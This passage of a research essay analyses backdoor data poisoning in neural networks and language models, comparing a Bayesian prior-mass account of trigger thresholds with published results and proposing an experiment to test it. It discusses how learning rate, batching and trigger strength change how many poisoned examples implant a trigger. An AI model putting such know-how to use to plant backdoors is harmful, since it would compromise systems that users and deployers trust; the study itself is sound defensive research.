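In the 66-bit example, four poisoned examples give a volume ratio of 4 × 20 − 66 = 14 bits, so Bayesian sampling would return the trigger rule about 16,000 times as often as memorization. If half of the trained networks memorized instead, the density ratio would have to be −14 bits. A researcher who has measured B and b can calculate the density ratio this way from the fraction of trained networks that memorize. If the density ratio were a constant D for every trigger, the trigger rule would become more common than memorization near k = (B − D)/b instead of B/b.

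### Evidence that the training procedure matters

A Bayesian posterior depends on which examples are in the training set, but not on their order or the learning rate. Souly and colleagues found that both affect how well poisoning works. When they lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In another experiment, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and the trigger's success rate fell close to zero after 100,000 clean examples, even though clean examples without the trigger are not evidence against the trigger rule.

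In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, concentrating the poisoned examples in fewer batches also made them less effective, so it took more of them to implant the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. If so, the threshold partly reflects the number of steps, and the same examples could have different effects depending on how the experimenter groups them into batches.

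The change was also more gradual than the Bayesian calculation predicts. In the fitted formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the trigger success rate from 20% to 80% takes about 19 additional poisoned examples. Shifting the odds between two functions from 1:4 to 4:1 takes only four bits, and a single example supplies 6.6. The comparison is imperfect because the success rate is the share of prompts on which one model obeys the trigger, not the share of models that obey it. Networks that obey the trigger only part of the time would also make the curve more gradual.

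If halving the learning rate doubled the threshold for every trigger, B could still predict which triggers need more examples. That would be useful, though it is a weaker claim than the one Mingard and colleagues make.

### Trigger strength and the amount of clean data

Seddik and Seddik offer their single-neuron model as an explanation for the near-constant number of documents. In the model's linear part, a trigger's effect on the score is proportional to πα², where π is the fraction of poisoned examples in one class and α is the trigger's strength. In the squared part, the poisoned data create a detector with weight proportional to πα², and a triggered input multiplies this by α², making the effect proportional to πα⁴. These products explain the exponents of −1/2 without feature learning and −1/4 with it. On handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% poisoned examples and a strength of 1, the trigger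 worked 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without.

But this doesn't explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. For a trigger of fixed strength, success in both cases depends on the fraction π, so a hundred times as much clean data requires a hundred times as many poisoned examples. In the language-model experiment, the poisoned fraction fell by a factor of 22 from the smallest models to the largest. According to the formulas, the same number of documents would succeed only if the trigger were 2.2 times as strong with feature learning, or 4.7 times without, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. In this model, feature learning reduces the effect of dilution but doesn't remove it. The model also assumes unlimited data, and its experiments used poisoned fractions between 1% and 36%, thousands of times higher than in the language models.

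The model's formulas allow a constant number of poisoned examples if clean data never vary in the direction of the trigger. When the trigger lies along one of the data's principal directions, the required strength is proportional to the standard deviation of clean inputs in that direction. (The paper's text reverses this relationship, but this is what the formula gives.) As the variation approaches zero, so does the required strength, whatever the fraction of poisoned examples.

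Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove a similar result for a single poisoned example. For a linear classifier trained on n clean inputs of length at most R, the attack works if the poisoned input's length L satisfies

L > ½ [nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)],

where τ limits the overlap in direction between the poisoned input and the clean ones, and C sets how much errors count relative to the penalty on large weights. With 1,500 clean images of length 10, an overlap limit of 0.1 and C = 1, the poisoned input would need a length of about 1,500, or 150 times that of a clean image. Twice as many clean images would require twice the length. But if the clean images don't use the trigger's direction at all, τ is zero and any length above 1 is enough, however many clean images there are. In that case the poisoned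 classifier also behaves exactly like a clean one on clean images.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and much shorter inputs worked in the experiments. Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to ReLU networks that are wide enough and whose weights stay close to their initial values during training. The theorem doesn't use prior mass, but it agrees with the earlier linear example, where a trigger in an unused direction with a strength of 1 and a margin of 2 took 5.5 bits. Each poisoned example provides 6.6 bits, so one is enough. At a strength of 0.3, the backdoor takes 36 bits and needs six poisoned examples.

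This suggests a test with two patches on the digit classifier. The corner pixels are almost always black, so the number of poisoned examples needed for a corner patch should stay about the same as the clean set grows. The number should rise for a patch in the middle, where the digits vary a lot. If prior mass explains the difference, B should also rise with the clean set for the middle patch but not for the corner patch.

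### Predictions for learning curves

Cinà and colleagues vary the weight of the poisoned examples instead of their number. They multiply the loss on these examples by a factor β, raise β from 0 to 1, and plot the trained classifier's loss on stamped test images. The resulting backdoor learning curve shows how large β must be before the classifier learns the trigger.

On the Bayesian account, β multiplies the penalty e, so the switch should occur near β = B/(ke) as long as memorization takes more bits. With B = 66 bits and a penalty of 6.6 bits per poisoned example, the loss on stamped images should drop at β = 0.5 for 20 examples and at 0.25 for 40. Cinà and colleagues did find that the curve falls sooner with more poisoned examples. It also falls sooner with larger or more visible triggers, and later with a stronger penalty on large weights. We would expect this from the linear example,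 where stronger triggers and larger weights both reduce B. But these changes also make the trigger easier or harder to learn, so they don't show that prior mass is the cause.

Cinà and colleagues compare classifiers by the slope of the curve at β = 0, which is a poor substitute for the position of the drop. For eight ResNet image classifiers, the slope, rescaled so that 1 means the fastest learning, was always between 0.995 and 1, while the trigger success rate ranged from 42% to 95%. This is possibly because they used too many poisoned examples. With 500 examples at 6.6 bits each, even a 66-bit backdoor would appear at β = 0.02, which looks like a steep slope at zero. Using few enough examples to place the drop near the middle of the curve would make it easier to locate.

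### An experiment to test B

A direct test would use many triggers on one small task, such as the seven-and-one classifier, measure B for each trigger, and publish the predicted thresholds before any training on poisoned data. With 50 million accepted networks, guess and check could measure about 40 triggers at once, as long as B is no more than about 19 bits for each. Density-of-states runs could add a few rarer triggers. The patches should differ in size, contrast, position and target label.

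Ordinary poisoned examples are too informative to test the estimate in this range. Each carries 6.6 bits, so triggers between 2 and 19 bits would all need between one and three examples, which is too narrow a range to tell a good prediction from a bad one. The learning-curve method can solve this by counting each poisoned example as a tenth of a clean one. Each then carries 0.66 bits, and the predicted thresholds run from 3 to 29 examples. The experimenter has to fix the number of training steps in advance, because a flexible network may eventually fit even examples with a low weight.

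For each trigger and each number of poisoned examples, the experimenter trains 100 networks from new random weights drawn from the distribution used to measure B. The threshold is the number of poisoned examples at which half of the networks reach a 90% trigger success rate on new sevens and still meet the clean standard. Testing ten numbers for each of 40 triggers takes 40,000 short training runs, well below the million that Mingard and colleagues ran for a single comparison. The experimenter should use the same number of clean images, optimizer, batch size and method of mixing poisoned examples into batches throughout.

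Strong triggers can confound this test because a large, bright patch probably has a low B and also produces large gradients. B could therefore correlate with the thresholds even if prior mass had no effect on what SGD learns. The most informative comparisons are between triggers that have the same size and contrast but differ in B. If B is 8 bits for one such patch and 16 bits for another, the predicted thresholds are 12 and 24 examples. The experimenter should also record the size of the first gradient step toward the target label for each trigger, and check whether B still helps to predict the threshold after controlling for that size.

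Two controls need the same test. The first, sevens with unrelated patches, provides b before training and shows afterward how readily SGD memorizes exceptions. The second, the harmless rule with a "marked seven" label, should follow the same relationship between bits and examples as the backdoor. Guess and check can also be run on a few poisoned examples. It samples from the posterior exactly, so if the formula fails there, the error is in the formula or the measured bits, not in SGD.

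| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Thresholds match B / min(e, b) | SGD follows prior mass closely for triggers on this task |
| Thresholds rise with B, but all are too high or too low by a similar factor | B ranks triggers correctly, but the training procedure changes how much each example counts |
| Thresholds rise with B only when triggers differ in size or contrast | Ease of learning explains the thresholds, and B adds nothing |
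| No relationship, even though guess and check follows the formula | The density ratio outweighs the volume ratio |
| Shared patches need as many examples as unrelated ones | The networks memorize, and the thresholds do not measure B |

Changing the learning rate is known to move the thresholds, so repeating the training at a second rate would show whether the ranking of triggers stays the same. Comparing optimizers would also be useful, because Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam partly cancels the advantage simple functions have in weight space. If so, B should predict the thresholds better for plain SGD.

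All the networks in this test must start from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so the relevant prior is the distribution of networks near that model, not the initialization distribution. A language model that can already write German only has to connect the trigger to that ability, which may take far fewer bits than building both the ability and the connection from random weights. The fine-tuning results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the pretrained ResNets therefore can't test a B measured at initialization. The 72 language models trained from random weights could in principle, but they are much too large for any current method of measuring B. Gan and Isola's method of making small random changes to the weights could measure B around a pretrained model instead. The result would depend on the size of those changes, so the experimenter would have to match that size to how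 far fine-tuning moves the weights.
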